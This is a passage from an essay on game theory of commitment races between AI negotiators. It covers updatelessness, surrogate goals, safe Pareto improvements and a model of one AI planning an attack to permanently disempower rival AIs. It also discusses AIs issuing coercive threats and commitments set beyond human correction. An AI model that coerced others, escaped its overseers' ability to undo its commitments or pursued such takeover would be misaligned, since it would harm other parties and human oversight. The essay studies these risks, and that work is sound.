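The objection is more convincing if capable agents turn out not to be consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense. Evolution and culture have given people habits of resisting exploitation, such as anger at unfair treatment, and AIs trained on human behaviour may pick up some of them. (Deliberate policies of refusing unequal demands are a separate matter.) As found earlier, a demand for 75 is worth making only if the other side is more than 55 per cent likely to give way, so the incentive to make it disappears if most opponents would refuse. But someone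 rushing to commit might not check how common such opponents are.

Another hope is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo would welcome this but doesn't think we should count on it. A better reason for doubt is that committing first works against an opponent that gives way, and an AI can understand this but misjudge whether its opponent will.

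### Committing before looking

The argument also assumes that AIs are short of time. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, disputes this for AIs that learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). According to the post, such an AI can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it doesn't simulate the other side until it has finished, because nobody can influence it in the meantime. The only other limit is that its deliberations must not become too long for others to simulate.

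This removes the need to hurry, but not the risk of a clash. If both sides in the standard example refuse to look until they have committed, they are playing the unseen game, which ends in conflict 69 per cent of the time. Extra time helps only if it leads them to make compatible demands.

The post therefore adds a way to make small mistakes cheap. Two sides divide a pie, and each commits to a share before looking at what the other has claimed. If each claims 49 per cent, there is no problem. But suppose each claims 51 per cent. Each is then bound to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, and to destroy a further half a per cent for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with y per cent, then

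y = 49 − (51 − y)/2

so y = 47. Only 6 per cent of the pie goes to waste, whereas in the standard example any overlap at all would have cost them the deal.

The extra punishment discourages greed. If each side destroyed only what the other took beyond its fair share, a greedy side could claim 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 from anyone who claimed only 30, and would still keep 49 against anyone else. However, the extra punishment also leaves both sides with much less when their claims overlap more. If both sides claim c per cent under the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3c. Claims of 55 per cent leave them with 35 each, claims of 60 leave 20, and claims of two thirds leave nothing. The scheme therefore works only for parties that already roughly agree about what is fair.

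The post's author soon lost confidence in the argument. By 13 April the author gave it a 75 per cent chance of working, because an AI deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side well enough to be influenced. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an AI plans to resist all ultimatums, but will yield to anyone who became irrevocably bound to one before realising that the AI would make this exception. The exception seems harmless, since by definition it can't have encouraged those people, and it saves the AI from pointless fights with them.

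But if AIs make this exception, agents can benefit from binding themselves to an ultimatum, as long as they do it in ignorance. The advantage goes back to whoever commits earliest and knows least, which is the problem the post set out to solve. The author still thought the scheme for dividing the pie might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

An AI that reasons causally gives in to any rival that it knows has already committed. It could avoid this only by committing before it finds out whether the rival has, and it would then risk a clash if both had committed.

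### Updateless agents

An updateless agent keeps to the plan that looked best beforehand. If that plan is to refuse 25, it will still refuse after hearing that a rival has committed itself. It therefore seems to have no reason to race, because it can always act the way it would have wanted to commit to acting. Defenders of the idea add that such an agent needn't avoid learning anything about its rival, because it has already decided which facts should affect what it does.

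Two updateless agents can still clash. If each refuses to let the other's demand affect its own, they are playing the unseen game again, and each chooses according to its starting beliefs. Suppose each starts out believing that the other will insist on 75 half the time. Each then expects an average of 47.5 from insisting and 37.5 from being ready to adapt, so both insist and both get 20. Each has followed the best plan given its starting beliefs, and learning that those beliefs were wrong doesn't change what it does.

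Agents face a trade-off that no known decision theory removes. An agent that adjusts its demands to what it learns about its rival can avoid conflict, but the rival can then exploit it. If it instead sets its demands without using what it learns, it keeps its bargaining power but relies on older and worse beliefs. Which approach is better depends on who the agent will meet, and two agents with different starting beliefs may make incompatible choices.

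A variant called open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its plan when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. In the example of the two AIs that punish bullying, this might help if one had never heard of the other's standard of fairness, but not if both knew of both standards and each preferred the one that gave it more.

Becoming updateless can also be a way to commit first. According to Kokotajlo, consequentialists have strong incentives to make this change to themselves as soon as possible, because it is like making many commitments at once. Real agents cannot work out every consequence of their beliefs, so they must decide how long to think before changing. An AI that changes too early locks in plans based on poor beliefs, but if it waits, it may learn about someone else's commitment first. As with any kind of stubbornness, the change protects the AI only if others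 know about it.

It isn't clear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Updateless agents that start out expecting others to yield would gain a lot from agents that do yield, but lose heavily when they met each other. Adaptable agents would avoid most fights, but might gradually lose their resources to anyone who committed first.

### A waiting period

Instead of changing how AIs reason, one proposal changes how commitments take effect. It needs a shared system for making commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each party publishes one. The main rules are:

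1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, and the party that made it can withdraw it until then.
2. Before the period ends, each party submits its final decision, to keep or withdraw, in a scrambled form that nobody else can read. It reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's decision only if the other party's waiting period ends first.

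Suppose the rival publishes a demand for 75, and a second later the AI publishes the same demand before it has seen the rival's. Ordinarily both would be stuck with 20. Under these rules, the AI has time to notice the clash and, because it published second, has three options. The table shows how many units the AI gets under each.

| AI's final decision | Rival keeps its demand | Rival withdraws |
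|---|---|---|
| **Keep the demand** | 20 | 75 |
| **Withdraw** | 25 | 50 |
| **Withdraw only if the rival keeps its demand** | 25 | 75 |

The last option is at least as good as the others whatever the rival does, so a causal AI chooses it. The rival expects this and keeps its demand. The two sides end up with 75 and 25, and nothing is wasted.

The secrecy in the second rule prevents a new race. If the AI could prove early that it would keep its demand whatever happened, the rival would prefer to withdraw and take 25. Both sides would then rush to prove they would keep their demands, just as they had rushed to commit.

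An additional rule lets the two sides improve on a hasty outcome. The later party can offer a new arrangement, and the earlier party can agree to withdraw its commitment if the later party carries it out. For example, if the AI noticed a way to raise the total from 100 units to 110, it could offer the rival 80 and keep 30.

The protocol prevents clashes, but it doesn't prevent transfers or end the rush to publish first. The earlier party still gets 75 and the later one 25, so both would still spend resources on speed, as the firms in Tullock's model do. The protocol might even encourage more parties to publish aggressive demands, since they would no longer lose anything from a clash.

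It could also break down in several ways. A party that wants a reputation for ruthlessness may keep its demand even when it published second, accepting 20 now to deter later opponents. A party could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to submit it. If the go-between is known to be reliable and keeps the scrambling key secret, everyone will believe the announcement, but nobody will have the proof needed to cancel the commitment.

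The protocol's most serious weakness is that parties could commit outside the shared system. The rules work only if doing so is harder or less believable, which requires nearly everyone to use the system and perhaps to penalise those who don't. A party that can already commit faster than the others may prefer to keep that advantage, so the protocol is more likely to be adopted before anyone knows who will be fastest.

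## What would weaken the incentive to commit first

A rival commits first against a causal AI because doing so raises the rival's share from 50 units to 75. A proposal weakens this incentive only if it lowers what the rival can expect from committing, ideally to 50 or less. The waiting period described above prevents clashes but doesn't weaken the incentive, because the earlier party still gets 75. Making a deal Stackelberg resilient would weaken it, but the parties would have to redesign the deal. Other proposals change how the AI answers demands, what each side knows, or what happens when talks fail.

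### An AI known to refuse unfair demands

Suppose the AI refuses any deal that leaves it with less than 50, and the rival knows this. Committing to 75 would now get the rival 20 instead of 50, so it doesn't commit. The AI gets 50 without having to refuse anything. (An updateless AI behaves the same way if refusing was its original plan.)

A policy of refusing to give way leaves the AI worse off only when a rival has committed anyway, perhaps because it didn't believe the AI would refuse. The AI then gets 20 instead of 25. Suppose a share s of rivals commit whatever the AI's policy is, and the rest commit only against an AI that gives way. An AI that refuses averages 20s + 50(1 − s), while one that gives way gets 25 every time. Refusing is better when s is below 5/6. If each conflict left the AI with −100 instead of 20, s would have to be below 1/6.

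Experiments on the ultimatum game show that refusals can remove the gain from unfair demands. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. According to *ultimatum game*, an online reference page, a causal responder accepts $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. People refuse low offers much more often than a causal responder would. The table gives acceptance rates that the page cites and what they imply for the proposer.

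| Offer to the responder | Accepted | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

These proposers would do best by offering half. But about 92 per cent of subjects who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4, so proposers facing them would average $5.52 from that offer and $4.95 from an even split. Refusals by these subjects would deter very unfair offers but not slightly unfair ones.

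A player may also refuse an offer because of how it views its own worth. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* models a player with a Kantian conception of dignity, who gets a larger share in a one-off ultimatum game because she will reject insulting offers.

The effect of a refusal policy depends on the minimum the AI will accept. A causal proposer that knows the responder will refuse anything under $9 offers $9. An AI in the standard example that refused anything below 75 would be making the same demand as an aggressive rival. Even two moderate parties can do badly if they disagree slightly about what each should get. If the AI insists on 50 and the rival sincerely believes it is entitled to 51, each gets 20, and they waste 60 units because of a one-unit disagreement.

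### Refusing some of the time

The same page describes a gentler policy suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. The responder always accepts a fair offer, and accepts an unfair one just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If $5 is fair, the responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of 83 per cent. The proposer then expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder expects $3.32, whereas always refusing the $4 would leave it with nothing.

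In the standard example, a rival gains by committing to 75 only if the chance that the AI accepts is above the threshold found earlier, 30/55 or about 54.5 per cent. An AI that accepts no more often than that leaves the rival expecting 50 at most. Against a rival that is already bound, the AI expects

25 × 30/55 + 20 × 25/55 ≈ 22.7

which is 2.3 units less than it would get by always accepting, and 2.7 more than by always refusing.

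For a demand of x, the highest safe probability is 30/(x − 20). The last three columns show the AI's average payoff against a rival committed to each demand.

| Rival's demand | Highest safe chance of accepting | AI always accepts | AI refuses at random | AI always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 97% | 49 | 48.1 | 20 |
| 55 | 86% | 45 | 41.4 | 20 |
| 60 | 75% | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| 75 | 55% | 25 | 22.7 | 20 |

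Random refusal is most useful against small excesses, where the two sides may honestly disagree. If the rival demands 51, the AI loses about 1 unit on average by refusing at random instead of accepting, whereas it loses 29 by refusing outright. In practice the AI would accept slightly less often than the table allows, and would fall further below the table's rate as the demand grew, so that the rival did worse the more it asked for.

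The AI has to know the rival's payoffs to choose the right probability. If conflict gave the rival 30 units and the default division stayed at 50, the limit on the probability of accepting a demand of 75 would be 20/45, or 44 per cent. If the AI still accepted 54.5 per cent of the time, the rival could expect about 54.5 units and would again gain by committing.

The rival also has to be able to tell this AI from others. Suppose it can't, and 20 per cent of AIs always accept. To keep the average acceptance rate at 54.5 per cent, the others can then accept a demand for 75 only 43 per cent of the time. If more than 54.5 per cent of AIs always accept, rivals gain by committing even if all the others always refuse. A large number of causal AIs can therefore lead rivals to commit against stubborn AIs too. The ultimatum page suggests that people may refuse low offers so often for a related reason,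 which is that some of the responders a proposer might meet are pushovers.

It is less clear how an AI should treat rivals that would have committed whatever its policy was. Nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't make fields yield more. But under Yudkowsky's approach, an agent that meets a robot built to reject anything under $9 should offer $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. Otherwise, other agents could profit by turning themselves into such robots. In a discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one commenter argues that an agent should give in to a "stone", a player with almost fixed behaviour, to the extent that giving in doesn't affect whether more stones appear. The agent still has to work out whether it faces a stone or a rival that made itself look like one.

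### Disagreements about fairness

A refusal policy needs a standard of fairness, and the rival may have a different one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent in this situation accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than under a fair one.

Suppose the AI thinks 50 units each is fair, and the rival thinks it deserves 55 because it supplied more of the equipment. They could settle on 49 for the rival and 44 for the AI, and let the other 7 go to waste. The rival would have got 50 by accepting the AI's standard, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. Nor does the AI, which would have got 45 by accepting the rival's standard. Both still do much better than the 20 each would get from conflict.

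Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the discussion of that post, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. Here the rival would get 50 and the AI 45, wasting only 5. A commenter objected that a party's payoff would then not depend on its own claims, so it could hurt the other side by claiming more without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, a party loses a little whenever it exaggerates its claim. *Cooperative Oracles* turns his idea into a formal model in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited.

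None of these rules determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each party has a standard, and if those standards are far apart, the parties lose much of the surplus. If a rival sincerely believes it deserves 75, an AI following the random policy still refuses about 45 per cent of the time. Some waste may be unavoidable, since Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and remove every reason for the parties to lie about their preferences.

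### Why a causal AI would need to bind itself

A causal AI wouldn't carry out either policy of its own accord, because it still prefers 25 to 20 once a rival has committed. Even if it draws a random number to decide and the result is to refuse, it does better by accepting. For either policy to work, something must bind the AI to it before the rival decides whether to commit. The AI could hand the negotiation to a program that nobody can alter, or its developer could train it to choose differently. For random refusal, the rival must also be able to check the probability of refusal, because seeing the AI accept once doesn't show whether it always accepts.

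Timing still matters, because a causal AI has a reason to bind itself only against rivals that haven't yet decided, and it must do so before they can threaten to punish it for trying. But a commitment to take at least 50 does much less harm than a commitment to take at least 75. If the rival learns of the commitment to 50 in time, the two settle on the default division and neither loses anything.

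### Hiding the disposition

A rival that is less than 55 per cent sure that an AI reasons causally doesn't commit to 75. An AI that keeps its disposition secret may therefore get 50 without having to refuse a demand. To keep it secret, the AI's owner could keep its code and instructions private and prevent rivals from testing copies.

Whether concealing how an AI reasons weakens the incentive depends on how many AIs are causal. Suppose 70 per cent are causal, the rest are stubborn, and none reveals which kind it is. Rivals commit against all of them, because 70 per cent is above the threshold. A stubborn AI then gets 20, but could get 50 by proving that it is stubborn. Once every stubborn AI has done so, rivals can infer that any AI without such proof is causal.

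If only 40 per cent of AIs are causal, rivals don't commit against an AI they know nothing about. Stubborn AIs then don't need to reveal themselves, so causal AIs can stay hidden among them. Secrecy therefore protects causal AIs best when they are a minority.

Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, point out that AIs that can inspect each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, but can also verify cooperative ones. An AI that hides how it decides can't easily prove that it will keep a promise or refuse an unfair demand.

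### Avoiding news of commitments

An AI could also arrange not to hear about a commitment before it acts. For example, it could instruct a program to sign any contract worth at least 50 units and ignore all other messages until the deadline. A rival that sees this instruction gets 50 by meeting the terms and 20 by insisting on 75, so it no longer gains by committing.

The fixed minimum is essential, because an AI that only stopped reading its messages might still guess that the rival had committed and lower its own terms to 25.

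Ignorance can leave the program worse off. The program would clash with any rival that had already committed to 75, and it would also not learn of other changes. Suppose the total had shrunk from 100 units to 60. The program would still insist on 50, leaving the rival 10, which is less than the 20 it would get from conflict, so the rival would refuse. They would lose a deal that could have given them 30 each.

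If both sides stop listening and are free to demand 75, each chooses without seeing the other's choice, as described earlier, and they end up in conflict 69 per cent of the time.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if rivals keep committing, the resulting conflicts might still be made less destructive. One possible way is a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni describes as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were.

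For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Two AIs could likewise agree to honour the result of a simulated war. Neither side has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

Safe Pareto improvements of this kind are meant to preserve bargaining power. A rival that would have demanded 75 from a causal AI still demands it, the AI still accepts, and the transfer is still 25. So these improvements don't weaken the incentive to commit first against an AI that gives way. DiGiovanni sees this as an advantage for the improvements' main purpose, preventing catastrophic conflict. Others could exploit a party that demanded less because of them, and conflict would become more likely if the party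 demanded more.

### Surrogate goals

A threat does less damage if the target's AI can be made to care about something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI leaves a market. Bob could give his AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If the AI cares about this as much as about the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way, but if the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. (DiGiovanni's version has the AI care slightly more about the new goal, so that Alice prefers the harmless threat.)

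A surrogate goal would leave the transfer in place. In the earlier example, a firm could cut off an AI's computing power, which would lower the AI's conflict payoff from 20 units to 5 and let the firm demand up to 95. If the AI had a surrogate goal, the firm could instead threaten to burn its own money, which the AI would treat as an equal loss, and still demand up to 95. If the AI refused, its owner would be left with 20 instead of 5.

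But suppose the AI gives in to a demand for 90. The owner then gets 10, even though refusing would really have left the owner 20. The owner has to let this happen, because if the firm expects the owner to step in and refuse, the firm will go back to threatening the computing power.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether the changed models gave in to the second as often as the original models gave in to the first. They compared several methods:

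- Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than the other methods.
- Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on example answers, gave the closest match.
- A three-step method came a close second. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

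In the last step, the model doesn't know that the original threat was harmless, so it has no reason to take the threat less seriously. This method also had the fewest side effects. In decisions about burning money that involved no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent after fine-tuning.

The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. The experiments measured only how the target responded. A surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the threatener believes the AI has that goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

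### Renegotiation programs

In DiGiovanni's earlier example, a doomsday device goes off because two AIs negotiating over a successor's values make clashing demands of 80 and 50 per cent. Each could instead submit a renegotiation program, which keeps its original demand and adds a fallback:

1. If the other side doesn't use a renegotiation program, act exactly as before.
2. If it does, make the same demand as before.
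3. If the demands clash, propose that both sides attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices, and do so if the other side proposes the same.

The AIs still make incompatible demands and fight over the successor, but nobody sets off the device. If the AI demanding 80 per cent had faced a causal AI that gave in, it would have taken its 80 per cent and the fallback would never have been used.

An AI may refuse to promise that it will withdraw its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains that if others can see that an AI will back down, they have a reason to demand more. The fallback avoids this problem only if it doesn't reward the other side for causing a clash.

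### How cheaper conflict can encourage commitment

In the standard example, committing is risky because each side gets 20 if both commit and clash, while a side that waits gets 25 if the other commits. If a fallback raised the payoff from a clash to 25, committing would never be worse than waiting. It would give the same 25 if the other side committed, and 75 instead of 50 if the other side waited. If the fallback raised the clash payoff above 25, committing would always be better.

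The table shows how this affects two sides that use the same strategy and choose without seeing each other's choices. Without a fallback, they commit with the probabilities found earlier. In the third column, they know that a clash will yield 25, so both commit. In the last column, a clash also yields 25, but both sides commit only as often as they would without a fallback.

| Payoff from a clash without a fallback | Average payoff without a fallback | With a fallback, both always commit | With a fallback, demands unchanged |
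|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.2 | 25 | 32.6 |
| −100 | 45.8 | 25 | 49.3 |

A fallback that helps everyone for any fixed set of strategies can therefore leave everyone worse off once they adapt to it. The loss is greatest where conflict was most destructive, because fear of conflict had kept most people from committing. The fallback still prevents the rare clash in which each side would lose 100.

A rival that is unsure whether it faces a causal AI also becomes more willing to commit first. If its payoff from conflict when the AI refuses to give way rises from −100 to 25, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure that the AI will give way, rather than about 86 per cent.

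### Participation independence

DiGiovanni proposes that an agent offer a fallback only to counterparts that don't use it as a reason to demand more. One way to make this precise is participation independence, which means an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. A causal AI could inspect its rival's program and work out what the rival would demand from an AI with no fallback. If the rival would demand 50 without the fallback but 75 with it, the AI withholds the fallback. If the demand is the same in both cases, the AI's bargaining position is no worse than if it had stayed out.

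This test catches a rival that raises its demand after finding that the AI has a fallback. It may miss a rival that raises its demands against everyone because it expects most of them to have one. Such a rival passes the test because it demands 75 whether or not this AI takes part, even though it would have settled for 50 if it had known in advance that the AI wouldn't take part.

A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't participate. DiGiovanni says that researchers haven't settled whether this condition is necessary. It is harder to check, because the AI has to know both what the rival's program does and what the rival would have chosen under different beliefs. If the condition is necessary, developers may have to give an AI a surrogate goal before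 it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that expected protection doesn't influence those commitments.

### When agents would choose a fallback for themselves

All parties gain if they use the same fallback, but each has to want to use it, and they may prefer different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how to get around this problem under certain assumptions.

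In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both get nothing. Each may insist on its favourite because it expects the other to give way. The proposed programs then work as follows:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their usual demands.
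2. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of fallback outcomes that it would accept.
3. Each side's set includes outcomes that are good for itself but give the other side no more than a certain floor, unless the other would have got more anyway. The floor is the other side's payoff in its least favourite efficient outcome, which is 1 here.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap that neither can improve on without hurting the other.

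Each side is then sure of at least 1, even if they can't agree on anything better. Offering this fallback doesn't encourage the other side to provoke a breakdown, because it gives them no more than a complete concession would.

If the standard example allows only 75–25 splits and the even split, each side is guaranteed at least 25, which is 5 units more than the 20 it would get from a clash. If each side could demand almost 80, a complete concession would leave little more than 20, and the guarantee would be worth almost nothing. The guarantee is worth much more when conflict is catastrophic.

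The result doesn't assume that the parties predict each other correctly. It does assume that:

- they submit their programs at the same time
- they can read each other's code and know all the payoffs
- they believe that nobody will bargain harder against them for offering the fallback
- they choose to offer it if doing so is at least as good as not offering it

A causal AI can meet these conditions. Macé and colleagues explain that each party must either believe its own choice is almost no evidence of what the others will choose, or ignore such evidence. A causal reasoner ignores it, so a causal AI could want to adopt the fallback for itself, but it would have to be bound to a policy of refusing.

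The assumption of simultaneous programs is a serious limitation here, because a rival gains its advantage over a causal AI by committing before the AI acts. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument holds without this assumption, but that this still needs careful checking. Macé and colleagues say the version for sequential commitments needs stronger assumptions about beliefs, and it relies on participation independence.

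The belief that nobody will bargain harder could also be wrong. A rival may avoid learning much about an AI for fear of being exploited, and look only at whether the AI uses safe Pareto improvements. If the rival takes their use as a sign of weakness, it may demand more. DiGiovanni also identifies a flaw in the 2024 algorithm, which offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same general method, including a counterpart that renegotiates more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but he says the fix still needs a formal check.

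In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. One concern is that early decisions could rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone tries them. According to the *Summer Update 2026* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, participants in a February workshop there stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for clearly bad behaviour. The agenda that followed in April includes tests of whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

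A sensible safety rule might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human.

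## Bargaining among many AI systems, firms and states

People usually oversee both a bargaining AI and its rival. A developer can retrain a model, a board can dismiss a negotiator, and a parliament can repeal a law. A commitment therefore holds only if these people cannot or will not undo it. Similarly, an AI that gives way easily can be exploited only if nobody on its side steps in before it signs.

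### Who would commit against whom

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that a party can use some commitment devices alone, for example by taking a step that is hard to reverse. Others need something shared, such as a reputation system, a trusted third party, courts or secure hardware. The available devices depend on who is bargaining.

| Who commits | What could bind it | Who could undo it |
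|---|---|---|
| **An AI against another AI** | Published code that the AI can't alter, a smart contract that holds a deposit, secure hardware | Its owner or developer, by retraining, replacing or switching off the AI |
| **A firm against a competitor's AI** | A factory already built, contracts with customers, a penalty owed to a third party | Its directors, whoever holds the penalty, or a court |
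| **A state against an AI that runs part of another state's economy or defence** | Sanctions that start automatically by law, troops already in place, automatic retaliation | Its leaders or legislature, usually at a political cost |

An AI's commitment looks firmer than a firm's or a state's, but the AI's owner can often overrule it. Suppose a purchasing AI binds itself to pay no more than $100, but its owner can log in and approve $110. The seller then has to judge how long the owner will wait before approving more, regardless of the AI's code. The owner could lock the instructions until the deadline, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them before then.

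A firm's strongest commitments are often physical. Once it has built a factory that is cheap to run, it will use the factory whatever a competitor's AI does, and the directors can't get the money back by changing their minds. Commitments can also help everyone, as in Dafoe and colleagues' example of a large firm that commits to a technical standard so that smaller firms know which one to adopt.

If an AI that runs a power grid or an air defence system has to respond within seconds, a state could time its demand so that the AI must answer before any minister hears of it. The state could also strengthen its demand by automating the threat behind it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

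The target's government could protect the AI by requiring human approval for large concessions. In the standard example, the rival commits only if it is more than about 55 per cent sure that its demand will succeed, so overseers who block such deals half the time would deter it, provided the rival knows about them. But the overseers have to be more stubborn than the AI. If they also prefer the 25 units from accepting to the 20 from refusing, they will approve the deal.

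Some commitment devices give no advantage to whoever moves first. In the system Zhu and colleagues designed, each agent proposes an action and sees the other proposals, which become binding only if every agent accepts. If a rival proposes to take 75, the AI can decline, and the two settle on 50 each. The agents can still use the system to cooperate, for instance in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues think most conditional commitment devices in society may already require the consent of several parties, as legal contracts do. A consent requirement protects a causal AI only if its rival has no other way to bind itself.

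### Sending an agent with different aims

Instead of giving an agent fixed instructions, a negotiator can send one with its own incentives, like the insurance company in Schelling's example. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied this method, now called strategic delegation, in competition between firms in 1987. They showed that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more with a manager who also cares about sales.

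In the duopoly described earlier, each firm produces 40 units and earns 1,600 when both choose at the same time. Suppose one firm's owner pays its manager a bonus of 30 per unit sold, offset by a lower salary, and the other firm knows this. The manager now wants to produce more. The firms still choose at the same time, but the new equilibrium is 60 units for this firm and 30 for the other. The owner earns 1,800, the same as if the firm had moved first.

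The other owner can do the same. If both choose their bonuses in advance, each pays 24 per unit and each firm produces 48. The price falls to 24, and each firm earns 1,152. Both owners would have been better off if neither could have hired a biased manager. (When firms compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that owners do the opposite and discourage their managers from chasing sales, which leads the other firm to raise its price too.)

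Similarly, an owner choosing an AI negotiator can send a flexible causal AI or one bound to demand 75. The committed AI does better if the other side will adapt, and the flexible one does better if the other side has already sent a committed AI. An owner who reasons causally may still choose an AI that doesn't, because the choice affects what the other side does.

The owner could also keep a causal AI and change its aims. As noted earlier, a causal AI refuses a share of 25 if it dislikes being exploited more than it dislikes losing 5 units. If the owner made it dislike accepting any share below 50 as much as losing 30 units, it would refuse all such shares, so a rival would gain nothing by committing against it.

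Both kinds of delegation work only if the other side knows the agent's aims and believes that the owner won't change them. When the agent is software, the owner can make its aims easier to know by publishing the code. But the other side has less reason to believe those aims will last, because the owner can replace the code overnight.

### A population of committed and flexible AIs

Suppose many owners each choose an AI, and the AIs meet in random pairs to divide 100 units. Biologists call this kind of contest Hawk–Dove. The hawks are AIs committed to demanding 75, and the doves are flexible causal AIs. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this style of analysis in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often avoid all-out fights.

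| Share of AIs that are committed | Average for a committed AI | Average for a flexible AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| 83% | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 95% | 22.8 | 26.3 |

If owners copy whichever type has been doing better, the population settles where five sixths of the AIs are committed, the same fraction as in the unseen game described earlier. Beyond that point, committed AIs meet each other so often that flexible ones do better. So rivals can exploit causal AIs repeatedly without driving them out.

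This changes if committed AIs can recognise each other. Suppose they demand 75 from flexible AIs but split evenly among themselves. A committed AI then gets 25 units more than a flexible one would against any opponent, so owners eventually stop using flexible AIs. Owners who switched late would lose out during the transition, but everyone ends up with 50, which is much better than the average of about 29 in the stable mix.

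In this setting, an AI that refuses anything below 50 does as well as a flexible one except when it meets an AI that has already committed, where it loses 5 units. Owners therefore have a reason to prefer flexible AIs as long as any committed ones remain. If more than about 45 per cent of AIs refuse, however, committing to 75 is no longer worthwhile, as found earlier. Everyone benefits from the AIs that refuse, but no single owner gains by deploying one unless rivals can recognise it and avoid committing against it.

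A few developers may supply most of these AIs, and a large developer's customers often bargain with each other. Suppose one developer sells only committed AIs and all other AIs are flexible. The same threshold applies, so its customers average more than 50 only if it has less than about 45 per cent of the market. Selling only committed AIs would therefore help a small developer's customers at everyone else's expense, but it would hurt a dominant developer's customers.

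### One powerful AI or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single superintelligent AI or several would shape the future. In their model, the first powerful AI plans an attack that would permanently disempower the others, while the second prepares a defence. The first wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI is about 15 days behind the first, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence takes about 3. The defence is then usually ready before the attack, and with modest uncertainty about each figure, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. If the second AI is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6, a single winner is almost certain.

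The same comparison applies to commitments. An early AI gains an advantage if it can commit before a later one has started up and protected itself, perhaps with its own commitment to take at least 50 units. But the loser of that race keeps 25 units and can bargain again, so committing first concentrates power less than a successful attack would.

The number of parties that commit early also matters. Suppose there are eleven AIs, each pair divides 100 units, and some of them have visibly committed to demanding 75 in every deal. The table gives each AI's total from its ten deals.

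| Early committers | Total for each committer | Total for each flexible AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 500 |
| 1 | 750 | 475 |
| 5 | 530 | 375 |
| 9 | 310 | 275 |
| 11 | 200 | – |

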